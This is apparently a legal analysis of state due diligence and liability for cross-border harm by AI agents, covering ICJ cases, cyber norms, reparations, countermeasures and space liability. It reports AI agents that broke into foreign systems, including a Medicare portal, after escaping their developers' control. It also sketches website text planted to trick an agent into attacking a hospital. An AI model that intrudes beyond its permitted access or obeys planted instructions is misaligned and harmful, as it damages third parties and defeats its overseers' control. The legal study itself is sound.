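| Did anyone assess the risk beforehand? | A preliminary check, then a full assessment if needed | The company's own study might do if the state required and reviewed it |
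| Did it notify and consult other states? | Whether it could identify them, and how quickly it warned them | Nobody could have named the injured state in advance, but a known escape would call for an alarm |
| Could it reasonably have done more? | Money, expertise, available safeguards and their cost | A rich state with its own AI testers would have few excuses |

The International Court of Justice treats the duties to assess, notify and consult as separate from the duty to take preventive measures, so a state can be responsible for breaching one even if it complied with the other. But these duties hardly matter if the government had no means of controlling the activity, or if a careful observer would have seen no significant risk, so those questions come first.

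Hindsight can distort judgments about due diligence, because after an accident it is easy to find the report that someone should have read or the inspection that would have caught the fault. The Court insists that the standard be applied objectively, to the facts of the particular state. This offers some protection, but a government still cannot determine from the standard in advance how many inspectors are enough.

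### The Commission's unfinished study

The International Law Commission is trying to clarify the standard across all of international law. It added the topic to its programme in May 2025 and appointed the New Zealand lawyer Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, traces the concept from the late nineteenth century and lists the issues to examine. The International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026), an official guide to the topic, described the work as in progress at the end of May, with nothing yet from the drafting committee. Members debated the report in early July. The International Law Commission (2026) lists no adopted text on due diligence among its decisions from the remaining weeks of the session, which closed on 30 July, so states have no new draft rules to cite.

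Some disagreements concern the concept of due diligence itself. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European government lawyers, Ridings (2025) asked whether due diligence is only a standard for measuring how well a state performs some other duty, or also a duty in its own right. She noted that states treat the *Corfu Channel* version as a duty in its own right when they describe the law of cyberspace, and that the climate opinions never explain what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one. She also asked whether due diligence brings fault back into the law of state responsibility after the Commission deliberately left it out of the 2001 Articles.

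Oyarzábal proposed treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty to prevent significant harm as its environmental version, and due diligence as the measure of compliance. This matters for claims outside environmental law because the significant-harm threshold and the impact assessment requirement would then belong to the environmental version. Several governments argued in the climate proceedings for a broader duty with a lower threshold. Oyarzábal warned that the Commission would have to explain how such a duty fits with its own Prevention Articles.

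He also warned against copying the environmental rules wholesale into other fields, since the Commission has adapted due diligence to each subject it has dealt with. The International Law Association, a private body of scholars and practitioners, had already tried to study due diligence across fields. He said it ended the project because it could not find a workable method.

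## Whether the duty covers AI systems and digital harm

Governments have discussed computer security at the United Nations since 1999 but still disagree on whether international law obliges a state to stop harmful activity that others carry out from machines on its territory. AI agents also cause harm through computer networks, so a claim over one would raise the same unresolved question.

An injured state could rely on the *Corfu Channel* duty, which concerns acts contrary to other states' rights and depends on what the origin state knew. It could also rely on the no-harm rule, which covers lawful activities too but developed around physical damage. A private company's software accident does not fit either rule well, because companies generally cannot violate another state's rights in the legal sense and nothing physical may have crossed the border.

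### A norm that governments called voluntary

Groups of government experts negotiated the main UN texts. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, trace how these groups came to separate binding law from voluntary norms. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). Their 2015 report included due diligence as a voluntary norm, under which states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with ICTs.

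Under the experts' 2021 report, which Kenny (2023) quotes, a state that is aware of such an act, or receives notice of it in good faith, is expected to take all appropriate and reasonably available steps to detect, investigate and address it. The report also calls this norm voluntary and non-binding, and experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed to that wording. A parallel group open to every UN member could not agree on any sentence about due diligence, and the subject went into its chair's summary instead.

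The next group, which met from 2021 to 2025, disagreed about whether existing law was enough. The EU, Japan and Australia thought it was, while Russia, China, Iran and Cuba wanted new binding rules to fill gaps. Brazil and the Philippines thought that discussing existing law could lead to new rules later. A government can ask for a treaty without denying that it already has duties, but its claim that the law has gaps doesn't help a claimant who argues that the law already exists.

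### What governments say in their own names

The Council of Europe has counted 35 states and two international organisations with published positions on international law in cyberspace. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* reproduces the relevant passages, and eight governments' views follow.

| Government | Is there a binding duty? | When a state must or should act |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | It knows or should know of an act against another state's rights; a separate duty covers significant cross-border harm |
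| Germany (2021) | Yes, as a consequence of sovereignty | It knows that a state or private actor is using its territory against other states' rights |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes, as an obligation in its own right | It knows or should know of a violation with sufficiently serious effects, which need not be physical |
| Japan (2021) | Yes, but its outer limits are unclear | At the least, after a credible warning about a group that it supports and that may cause serious harm |
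| Australia (2021) | Apparently, though it writes "should" | It is aware of an internationally wrongful act and able to end it |
| United States (2021) | Not shown to be general law | Someone notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No, because state practice is insufficient | It should take practicable steps, as a matter of responsible behaviour |
| Israel (2020) | No, not at present | It cooperates voluntarily, for example through national computer emergency teams |

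The United States said that it had not identified state practice, or a belief among states that the law requires such practice, that would support a general obligation. But it added that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". Any claimant would quote the word "must", which is strong language from a government that doubts the duty exists.

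In the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), Australia wrote only that a state "should" act, and only against an "internationally wrongful act" of which it is aware, a category that may not include a private company's accident. This wording is weaker than the Toolkit suggests when it lists Australia among the supporters of a binding duty.

Beyond these eight, the African Union, Austria, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway affirm a duty. New Zealand is not yet convinced, and would require actual knowledge if such a duty did apply. Argentina has said no obligation exists, and Canada is still studying the matter. Several of the supporters, including Norway and Austria, accept that a state should sometimes have known of an operation. Norway thinks this is more likely when the attacker used well-known malware than when the malware was new and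 sophisticated. Norway and Austria also say that states do not have to monitor everything on their networks.

### The Tallinn Manual and its critics

The best-known statement of a binding duty comes from scholars, in Rule 6 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017). In the manual, an international group of experts in a NATO-backed project tried to write down the law on cyber operations. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. The experts thought that private operations with such consequences could trigger the duty, even though private parties cannot usually break international law themselves.

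Rule 7, which concerns what the state must then do, is much less useful for AI. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), the experts required states to take reasonable measures to end a harmful operation but not to prevent one. An AI agent's break-in may be over before anyone notices it, so a government that has never regulated its AI laboratories could comply with this duty because it didn't learn of the break-in in time to stop it. Ireland's position suits the technology better. It would require a state to take reasonable steps in advance if the state is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend potentially harmful operations, though this still assumes that somebody intends the operation.

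Kenny rejects the idea that due diligence is a duty in its own right. He argues that it describes how carefully a state must carry out some other duty, so a claimant must first identify that other duty. In *Corfu Channel*, he argues, it came from the right of innocent passage through Albanian waters. He also knows of no state that has acted against cyber operations because it thought due diligence legally required it to, and notes that the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not recognise such a duty.

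Dias and Coco belong to the opposing school. They wrote *Cyber due diligence in international law* (2022), a report sponsored by the Japanese government. In earlier work that Kenny quotes, they argue that no special cyber rule is needed because states already have a "patchwork" of protective duties, drawn from *Corfu Channel*, the no-harm rule, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. In their view, these duties apply to computers unless states agree otherwise. Kenny replies that this merely divides one unproven general duty into several.

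Supporters and skeptics of the duty disagree mainly about the starting point. If *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule, a new technology needs no rule of its own, just as harm done with drones needs no separate customary rule. If the judgment concerned only shipping, supporters have to show state practice specific to computers, and they have little. Kenny reads a passage in the Srebrenica judgment as a warning against extending duties of prevention from one field to another, but the Court said there only that it was not deciding whether a general duty existed. The UN consensus is not conclusive either, since Canada, which helped to form it, has stated that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one.

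Supporters of the duty have the strongest case where a government knows of serious harm in progress and can stop it, since even the United States says that a government must then act. A legal duty to regulate software companies in advance has much less support. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* counted more than 25 states that treated due diligence as binding, but of these only Costa Rica and Norway relied on the prevention of cross-border harm.

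### When the damage is only data

The Prevention Articles require a physical link between an activity and its harm. If a tribunal accepted signals sent along cables and changes to the state of a disk as that link, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. Every computer intrusion would meet it, but so would a central bank's interest-rate decision, which also travels by cable and which the Articles exclude.

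In its official text, Costa Rica applies the duty to physical consequences beyond the natural environment, then adds that it "also believes" the duty covers non-physical harm, including harm caused through computers. It gives incitement to violence and disinformation campaigns as examples, and cites a 1936 treaty on broadcasting. The treaty is evidence that states can agree to prevent non-physical harm, but not that they must prevent it without an agreement.

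The *Corfu Channel* duty is not limited to physical harm. For example, the Czech Republic would count serious interference with critical infrastructure or medical facilities even if it caused no physical damage. The claimant must still identify a right that the activity infringed.

Many AI accidents would cause physical harm. An agent that opens a dam's gates, overheats a transformer or changes the settings on a hospital's infusion pumps acts through software, but it causes the kind of damage the Prevention Articles were written for. If corrupted hospital records lead a nurse to give the wrong dose, the patient's injury is physical, and the dispute would be over whether the chain of causes is too long. Systems that freeze without physical damage are harder to classify. Australia counts damage to the functioning of objects or critical infrastructure as damage when it discusses the use of force,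 and an injured state could apply that reasoning to a hospital that had to close. Copied files, stolen credentials and defaced web pages are the hardest cases, and they make up most of the known harm from 2026.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) avoid the cyber debate by arguing that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim only that experts cannot rule out extinction, not that it is likely.

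Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They regard this as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. Their footnotes include the main objections to this view. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, and the scholar Arie Trouwborst holds that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree over whether it requires states to regulate or only permits them to.

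Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but the right to life requires a state to protect people from threats that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says the duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody dies.

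This step is sound when people understand how the harm would happen, as engineers do with a reservoir that floods a village. But Druzin and colleagues place the risk of human extinction from AI in a category where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. The Committee has expressly endorsed precaution for environmental degradation and climate change, and extending it to AI is their own inference from the need to make the right effective. They also cite a European case against Romania that applied precaution to industrial risks, but the Court decided it under the right to private and family life. The break-ins of 2026 make a loss of control less speculative, though they are still far from evidence of a threat to the species.

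The duty must also extend to people in other countries. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on their own territory. That opinion concerned the environment, and the United States has never ratified the convention the court interprets. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend states' responsibility in a similar way when young people in Portugal tried to sue 32 other countries over climate change.

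Under the European cases, states must have laws on licensing, operation and supervision, but governments have a wide choice of means. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe before selling them. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*. They argue reasonably that a government may not ignore a credible threat to life from its laboratories. But their argument does not establish a duty to license AI, and it would give Australia little help because nobody's life was at risk there.

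### Did the United States breach a duty to Australia?

If Australia brought a claim over the Medicare portal before a tribunal with jurisdiction, it would have to base the claim on what American authorities failed to do, because the break-in was not an act of the United States. It would also need to name the right at stake, presumably its sovereignty over a government computer system. Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, quotes the US legal adviser Brian Egan saying that government lawyers were still studying precisely when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. The agent copied material from a statistics portal and is not known to have stopped the agency from doing its work, so Australia would have a stronger argument based on the intrusion itself than on interference with a government function.

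Australia would have to show that the United States should have foreseen the danger before the agent entered the portal on 18 June, because the AI break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public only later. It could point to years of expert warnings about losing control of AI, and to lawmakers who had taken them seriously. Druzin and colleagues recount that California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, which the governor vetoed, and that the Trump administration revoked an earlier federal order on AI standards. The United States would answer that the California bill was aimed at mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Foreseeing a catastrophe in general is different from knowing that one company's training run could reach a foreign website.

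After Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, a government could not easily plead ignorance. A careful government would have asked OpenAI what else its agents had entered. But the Medicare entry was already more than a month old, so this knowledge supports a complaint about the failure to warn, not the failure to prevent. Anthropic reported a fourth incident on 9 September, according to EJIL: Talk!, and by then there was little doubt that the problem extended beyond one company.

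Australia's best argument is that the United States has the capacity to regulate its AI laboratories. Israel objects to extending environmental duties to cyberspace because a state usually oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. A frontier AI laboratory looks more like the power plant. It has a known address, employs identifiable people and depends on large data centres, and its government can inspect it. After the *Alabama* award, the United States could not easily plead that Congress had given officials too little power. It could point to a narrow California law of 2025, which requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents, mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. That law shows some effort to regulate, but it is not suited to this accident.

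The American case is strongest on severity. Denmark supports a binding duty but excludes "inconveniences or minor disruptions", and the Tallinn experts required serious adverse consequences. Australia has published no figure for its loss, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed medical records. Australia could reply that the agent retrieved credentials from a government system and that OpenAI's agents had targeted several public bodies. The intrusions look worse together than individually, but a tribunal might still find them below the threshold.

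OpenAI discovered the entry in August but did not tell Australia until September. Supporters of a cyber duty disagree on whether a government must pass on such news. Austria says that due diligence entails, "at a minimum", informing the injured state. Italy says that the origin state should share relevant information but has no general obligation to do so. If OpenAI told American officials in August and they kept quiet, Australia would have a serious complaint. If the officials did not know, Australia would have to argue that a diligent government would have made the company report sooner. The United States could reply that Australia had no clear reporting rule of its own, and that Australian officials were also slow to pass on the company's email.

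Australia might also cite the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial oil pipeline in the United States. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the hackers were apparently based there. The comparison is partly fair, but Biden was making a political statement about criminals who could strike again. The United States accepts that a state must act when it has been notified of harmful activity and asked to stop it, and Australia is not known to have made such a request to Washington.

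On the public facts, a claim that the United States breached a duty by failing to prevent the June entry would probably fail. A claim about the weeks after 21 July is stronger, but it depends on what officials knew and on a duty to warn that the United States disputes. Even a successful claim might yield only a declaration of breach, as the claim against Costa Rica over its border road did. A claim over a similar accident now would be stronger because the United States could no longer call the risk unforeseen. If an agent stopped Medicare payments for a week, there would also be little dispute over severity.

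### Developer, data centre and user in three states

The Medicare case is relatively simple because OpenAI both built the model and gave it the task. Suppose instead that an American company builds an agent, a customer in Japan gives it a task, and the agent, running on servers in the Netherlands, damages a network in Australia.

No customary rule makes one of the three states the sole state of origin. The Prevention Articles define the state of origin by territory, jurisdiction or control, and each of the three has at least one of these links. Each would be responsible for its own lack of care, judged by what it knew and what it could do.

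The Netherlands can shut down the servers. It holds that a state must act against harmful use of networks on its territory wherever the user is, and Norway likewise treats a remote user's location as irrelevant. The Netherlands also says it may ask another country to shut down servers used against it, so it could hardly refuse the same request from Australia. But before Australia asked, Dutch officials would probably have had no reason to notice one customer's computing job among millions.

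Japan has power over the customer, who may have given a harmless instruction. The minimum duty set out in Japan's position concerns groups that the state supports, so it might require little here. Japan would bear more responsibility if it knew that the customer was using agents to attack foreign networks and did nothing.

The United States is best placed to make the developer test the agent and fix the fault. Yet it could say that the harmful activity did not come from American territory, since both the customer and the machines were elsewhere. Its 2021 statement refers only to activity "emanating from" a state's territory. Australia would have to rely on American jurisdiction over the company, which the Prevention Articles recognise but many of the cyber positions do not mention. This gap would let a developer's home state escape most scrutiny whenever the developer moved its computing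 abroad.

If the developer had published the model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone run a copy, its government could do little after the release, so any failure of care would have to be in what the government required beforehand. If the developer instead ran the agent as a service, it could still cut off the customer's access, and its government could order it to do so.

States that the traffic only passed through are less able to help. Australia's text covers wrongful acts "routed through" a state's territory, but Kenny notes that even an ordinary email may cross several countries. A transit state would seldom know what it was carrying, and blocking one cable might only send the traffic along another. A treaty could name one responsible state in advance. Without such a treaty, Australia would have to investigate three governments' knowledge and powers separately, and might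 find that each had left the precautions to the others.

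## Proof, compensation and countermeasures after a breach

To obtain compensation or other reparation, an injured state must prove the breach and, according to the United Nations text of the 2025 climate opinion, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the loss. Where the breach is a government's failure to supervise a company, the injured state must prove both that the AI agent corrupted the hospital's records and that better supervision would have prevented it.

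### Whether better supervision would have prevented the harm

In 2007, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but it did not order compensation for Bosnia. The Court would have done so only if it could conclude, with enough certainty, that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty, and it could not (*Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007). It treated its declaration of breach as sufficient redress. According to an article summarised in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, Bosnia had also not explicitly asked for money.

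The Democratic Republic of the Congo did better against Uganda, which had invaded it in the war of 1998 to 2003 and occupied the district of Ituri, where rebel groups also killed and looted. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the International Court of Justice presumed that Uganda's failures as an occupier had caused the injuries in Ituri, including those that rebels inflicted, unless Uganda proved otherwise. Uganda relied on the Srebrenica ruling, but the Court answered that the ruling had concerned only the Genocide Convention and that Serbia, unlike Uganda, had not been an occupier. Outside Ituri the Congo had to prove causation itself. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* notes that the Court gave little indication of how it established Uganda's liability there for damage by armed groups that Uganda had unlawfully supported.

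An injured state could argue that a government has at least as much control over a laboratory on its own soil as Uganda had over Ituri. But the Court tied the reversed burden to occupation, so a claimant should prepare to meet the causation test that Bosnia failed. That test may be easier to pass in an AI case, because engineers can often determine whether a closed network would have kept an agent off the internet, whereas nobody can know whether pressure from Belgrade would have stopped the killing at Srebrenica. It would be harder to show that a diligent government would have required the closed network and that the company would have obeyed.

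In the climate proceedings, the Court split proof of causation into two steps, asking first whether climate change caused an event and then how far a particular state's conduct caused the damage. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation for such diffuse harm, and others' argument that the Court should presume it. It also held that an injured state can pursue one responsible state without pursuing them all. That would help Australia in the example of the developer, data centre and user in three countries, though a tribunal might divide the compensation between the states at fault.

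The breach a state alleges also limits what it can recover. If officials in the origin state learned of the agent's escape but waited five days to disclose it, the injured state can recover the losses that prompt notice would have prevented, but not the damage the agent did on the first night.

An outsider may also have contributed to the accident, for example by planting text on a website that tricked the agent into attacking the hospital. Nuno Marques, who writes about AI systems that states themselves use in cyber operations, argues that known tricks are foreseeable and so do not break the chain of causation. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break it. The same reasoning should apply to a government that set no safety rules for a laboratory, provided a careful regulator would have known of the trick.

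### When the company holds the logs

The hospital has server records, which may show when someone entered, from which IP address, and which files changed. The company has records of the task it gave the agent, each command, the network settings of the test, and any internal warnings. A cloud provider may have the traffic data. The origin state has the messages between the company and its regulators, which would show what officials knew.

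The International Court of Justice can ask a government to produce documents and can formally note a refusal, but it has no power over a company. Whoever alleges a fact must generally prove it. In 2022 the court repeated that it can apply this rule flexibly where the other side is better placed to establish the facts, and it recalled the inferences it had allowed Britain to draw in *Corfu Channel*. A government that could order a laboratory to hand over its logs is better placed than a foreign hospital. However, the judges will not presume that missing evidence exists, or that it would have helped the party that wants it. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days and no law required it to keep them, the injured state might do better to argue that a diligent government would have made the company keep them.

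Judges also consider where evidence comes from. They are cautious about material that comes from a single source or that a party prepared for the case, and they prefer records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. They give particular attention to a state's admissions against its own interest. In the Congo case, some of the useful evidence came from Uganda's judicial inquiry into looting. OpenAI's statements about the Medicare portal are against the company's interest, but they are not admissions by the United States, and OpenAI chose what to publish. An official American investigation would carry much more weight.

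The Court gave little weight to the Congo's forms recording 5,440 deaths because most did not name the dead, many attributed the deaths to other forces, and none came with supporting documents. It also rejected a claim for damage to the national electricity company because the Congolese government, with its close ties to the company, could have supplied the proof itself. A tribunal may excuse a claimant for lacking evidence that the other side holds, but not for gaps in its own files, so a hospital should copy its damaged disks before rebuilding them.

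A tribunal can appoint its own expert on technical questions. The case note *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda* credits a court-appointed expert with helping to prove the link between Uganda's conduct and the looting of natural resources. In an AI case, an expert could replay the agent's commands or compare the company's account with the hospital's records.

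The injured state would not normally have to explain why the agent behaved as it did. If the complaint is that the government did not require a closed network, the agent's inner workings hardly matter, because a closed network would have stopped it regardless of what caused the behavior. Training records become important if the complaint is that the government should have required a particular safety test, since the injured state must then show that the test would have revealed the danger.

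### What full reparation includes

If a breach is still going on, the state must stop it, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. In an AI case this might mean ordering the company to shut an agent down or adopting the missing safety rules. A tribunal may also require assurances that the breach will not happen again.

Reparation for past damage has three forms, and a claimant may need more than one of them. Restitution puts things back as they were, for example by restoring the patient records and deleting stolen copies, though nobody can be sure that every copy of a file is gone. Compensation covers damage that restitution cannot repair, to the extent that the damage has a monetary value. It may include lost profits that the claimant can establish, but it must not punish. Satisfaction addresses harm that money does not, such as the affront of an intrusion, through an acknowledgement, an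 expression of regret or a formal apology. The Court usually regards its own declaration of breach as enough. OpenAI's apology to Australia was not satisfaction in this sense, because it did not come from a state.

The Congo sought more than $10 billion for just two kinds of loss, harm to people and damage to the national economy. It received $325 million in all: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Uganda had five years to pay, in equal instalments. The judges could not calculate exact losses, so they awarded lump sums within the range that the evidence suggested. The Congo had claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths, while the evidence pointed to between 10,000 and 15,000. Such lump sums are exceptional and require evidence that leaves no doubt that a substantial injury occurred.

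The Court rejected the Congo's entire $5.7 billion claim for damage to its economy. The Congo relied on a University of Kinshasa study built on a model by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Uganda then hired Collier and Hoeffler, who found serious flaws in the study. The Court did not decide whether a state can ever recover such losses. It held that an unbroken chain of events leading back to Uganda was not enough, because compensation does not extend to everything that follows a wrongful act. A government that blamed an AI outage for a fall in national output would face the same objection.

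### How the Court arrived at $378,890.59

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) is a smaller case, but it shows more clearly how compensation is calculated because the Court went through the claim almost item by item. Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed troops in a protected wetland that the Court later found to be Costa Rican. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million, and Nicaragua accepted no more than $188,504.

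| Item | Award |
|---|---|
| Lost benefits of the wetland, such as timber, wildlife habitat and carbon storage | $120,000.00 |
| Restoring the wetland | $2,708.39 |
| Flights and a satellite report during the Nicaraguan presence | $21,647.20 |
| Later inspection, satellite images and a second report | $28,970.40 |
| Building a dyke across one channel and checking it from the air | $185,414.56 |
| Interest on the three groups of expenses | $20,150.04 |
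| **Total** | **$378,890.59** |

The largest claim the judges refused was nearly $3.1 million for staffing two new police posts, because the posts served general border security. Costa Rica also recovered nothing for officials' regular salaries, which it would have paid anyway. It could have recovered overtime or the wages of extra staff if it had proved any. The judges awarded the cost of satellite images for only 30 of the roughly 200 square kilometres covered, at $28 per square kilometre, because watching the site did not require a larger area. They awarded one third of the cost of a report because only one of its three sections was relevant. But they allowed the full cost of spare materials for the dyke, since a cautious builder working in a remote wetland would have brought extra.

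The $120,000 is the least transparent figure. Costa Rica had valued the environmental damage at about $2.9 million, largely because it assumed the wetland would take 50 years to recover. Nicaragua's experts reworked the method and got $84,296. The judges thought this was too low and raised it to a round sum without explaining the calculation. Nicaragua paid the whole award on 8 March 2018, more than three weeks early, according to ESCR-Net.

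### Pricing an AI intrusion

The table applies the same standards to the hypothetical attack on the hospital, assuming that the claimant has proved the breach and the causal link and has met the rules on nationality and local remedies. The hospital's loss is $30 million, as before, and its government's own losses are another $61.5 million.

| Item | Claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring records and damaged systems | $6 million | Allowed, with invoices |
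| Outside investigators | $1.5 million | Allowed for work on this intrusion |
| Hospital's overtime and temporary staff | $2 million | Allowed |
| Hospital's lost income during the closure | $17 million | Uncertain: needs accounts, less the costs it saved |
| A better security system than the old one | $3.5 million | Probably fails as an improvement |
| Government's extra cost of treating patients elsewhere | $3 million | Allowed |
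| Compensation for patients harmed by delays | $4 million | Uncertain: needs medical proof for the injuries |
| Regular salaries at the national cyber agency | $1.2 million | Probably fails |
| Overtime at that agency | $0.3 million | Allowed |
| A permanent centre to monitor AI agents | $8 million | Probably fails, like the police posts |
| Lost national output | $40 million | Probably fails as too remote |
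| Affront to sovereignty | $5 million | Probably fails; a declaration instead |

The items likely to succeed come to $12.8 million, and the two uncertain ones could add as much as $21 million. More than 60 percent of the $91.5 million claim would probably fail. The award could shrink further if the hospital had already recovered part of the loss from the company, or if it had ignored a known security flaw, because the injured side's own negligence can reduce compensation.

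### Pressure on a state that refuses

An injured government can always take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as recalling its ambassador or barring the company from public contracts. A countermeasure, by contrast, would be unlawful if the origin state had not first committed a wrong. For example, the government might suspend payments it owes the origin state under a treaty.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set the conditions for countermeasures. The target must be a state that has committed a wrongful act, so a company's accident does not justify countermeasures if its government took proper care. The injured state must first demand that the wrongdoer comply, then announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.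 Countermeasures must aim at compliance, not punishment, and be proportionate to the injury. They should be reversible as far as possible and must end once the other state complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. If the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures.

The rules on countermeasures can limit a dispute. The injured state can release payments it has withheld, and the origin state knows from the demand what it must do to obtain them. But the injured state decides for itself whether a breach has occurred. If it is wrong, its own measure is a breach, and the origin state may respond with countermeasures. Some governments also want to omit the warning. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion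 need not always give notice. Acting without notice may protect secret methods, but the other state then has no chance to explain beforehand that the intrusion was an accident.

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams together on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing ecological danger, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's flow on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that both sides had acted unlawfully, because Hungary could not rely on necessity and the diversion was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

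### Disabling a foreign server

Suppose the agent is still altering drug doses in the hospital's records from a rented server in the Netherlands. The injured state's cyber agency could break into the server and stop it, but this would be hard to defend as a countermeasure. The Netherlands may have done nothing wrong, and a breach by the developer's home state would not excuse an intrusion on Dutch territory. A countermeasure must also aim to make a government comply with its obligations, and the aim here would be to stop the agent.

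Necessity fits better because it does not require an earlier wrong. It excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, if the act does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. The state that pleads it must not have contributed to the situation, and may still have to pay for the damage it does. The Commission's commentary cites the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other efforts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

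Patients' lives are an essential interest, but many pleas of necessity would fail because the operation must be the "only way" to protect that interest. It is not the only way if the hospital can disconnect its network and work on paper for a day, or if Dutch officials or the hosting company can switch off the server within the hour. An agent that was copying statistics from a public portal would not pose a grave enough danger to support the plea.

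Even a justified operation could widen the dispute. Dutch technicians would see a foreign government's tools inside a commercial data centre, perhaps before anyone had told them why. The same machine might be running an ambulance service's dispatch system, and if a failure killed people, the dispute could become one about the use of force. The injured state can lower the risk by contacting the Dutch authorities while it acts, pausing only the agent's process and leaving the rest of the machine running. It should also save a copy of the memory and logs, because wiping the server might destroy the best evidence for its claim.

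## The Space Liability Convention and the Cosmos 954 claim

If a foreign satellite had wrecked the hospital, the hospital's government would only have to prove that the satellite did the damage and that the other state was a launching state. States accepted these terms in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972, when almost everything in orbit belonged to the American or Soviet government. Canada is the only state publicly known to have claimed compensation under these treaties, after the Soviet nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada in 1978.

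### Why states answer for private spacecraft

At the start of the space age, the United States wanted private companies to be free to use outer space, and the Soviet Union wanted to ban them. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was the compromise (Pedrazzi, *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, 2008). It lets companies operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" there, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The "appropriate" state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously.

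Most lawyers read Article VI as a special rule of attribution. On this reading, if a company does something in space that the treaty forbids, its state has breached the treaty, even if no official instructed or controlled the company. Pedrazzi has argued for a narrower reading, under which the state is responsible only for failing to authorise and supervise the company. It could then escape responsibility by showing that it did both properly and that the company acted beyond its control. He acknowledges that this is a minority view.

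The treaty does not define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state. If a company from one country operates from another, both countries probably qualify. Several spacefaring states legally require licences both for launches from their territory and for launches by their own companies abroad, which suggests that they take this broad reading seriously, or at least want to be prepared in case a tribunal adopts it.

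Article VI concerns breaches of the treaty, while Article VII covers compensation for accidents. Article VII makes launching states liable for damage but does not mention fault or defences, and the treaty does not explain how the two articles relate to each other. The Liability Convention supplied the missing detail on compensation. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 29 November 1971, and it came into force on 1 September 1972.

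### Who pays, and for what

The full text of the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) is on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency. The convention defines a launching state as one that launches an object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility is used for it. One accident can therefore involve several launching states. If Japan paid for a launch that an American agency carried out from a French facility in Brazil, all four countries would be launching states. The injured state could claim full compensation from any of them, and the one that paid could then seek contributions from the others.

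The Convention does not mention private companies. This seldom matters, because the country a rocket leaves from is liable whoever owns the rocket. The Convention is harder to apply when a company launches from a ship on the high seas. Some scholars think it does not cover such launches, but most use Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to treat the company's home state as the launching state.

A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. It can reduce or avoid liability only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, and it cannot use this defence if its space activity broke international law. The convention has no exception for natural disasters or sabotage by outsiders.

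When one state's satellite hits another's in orbit, the owner of the damaged satellite must prove fault, which is difficult because no clear standards define careful conduct in space. If the wreckage then falls on a third country, both launching states are absolutely liable to it. They divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

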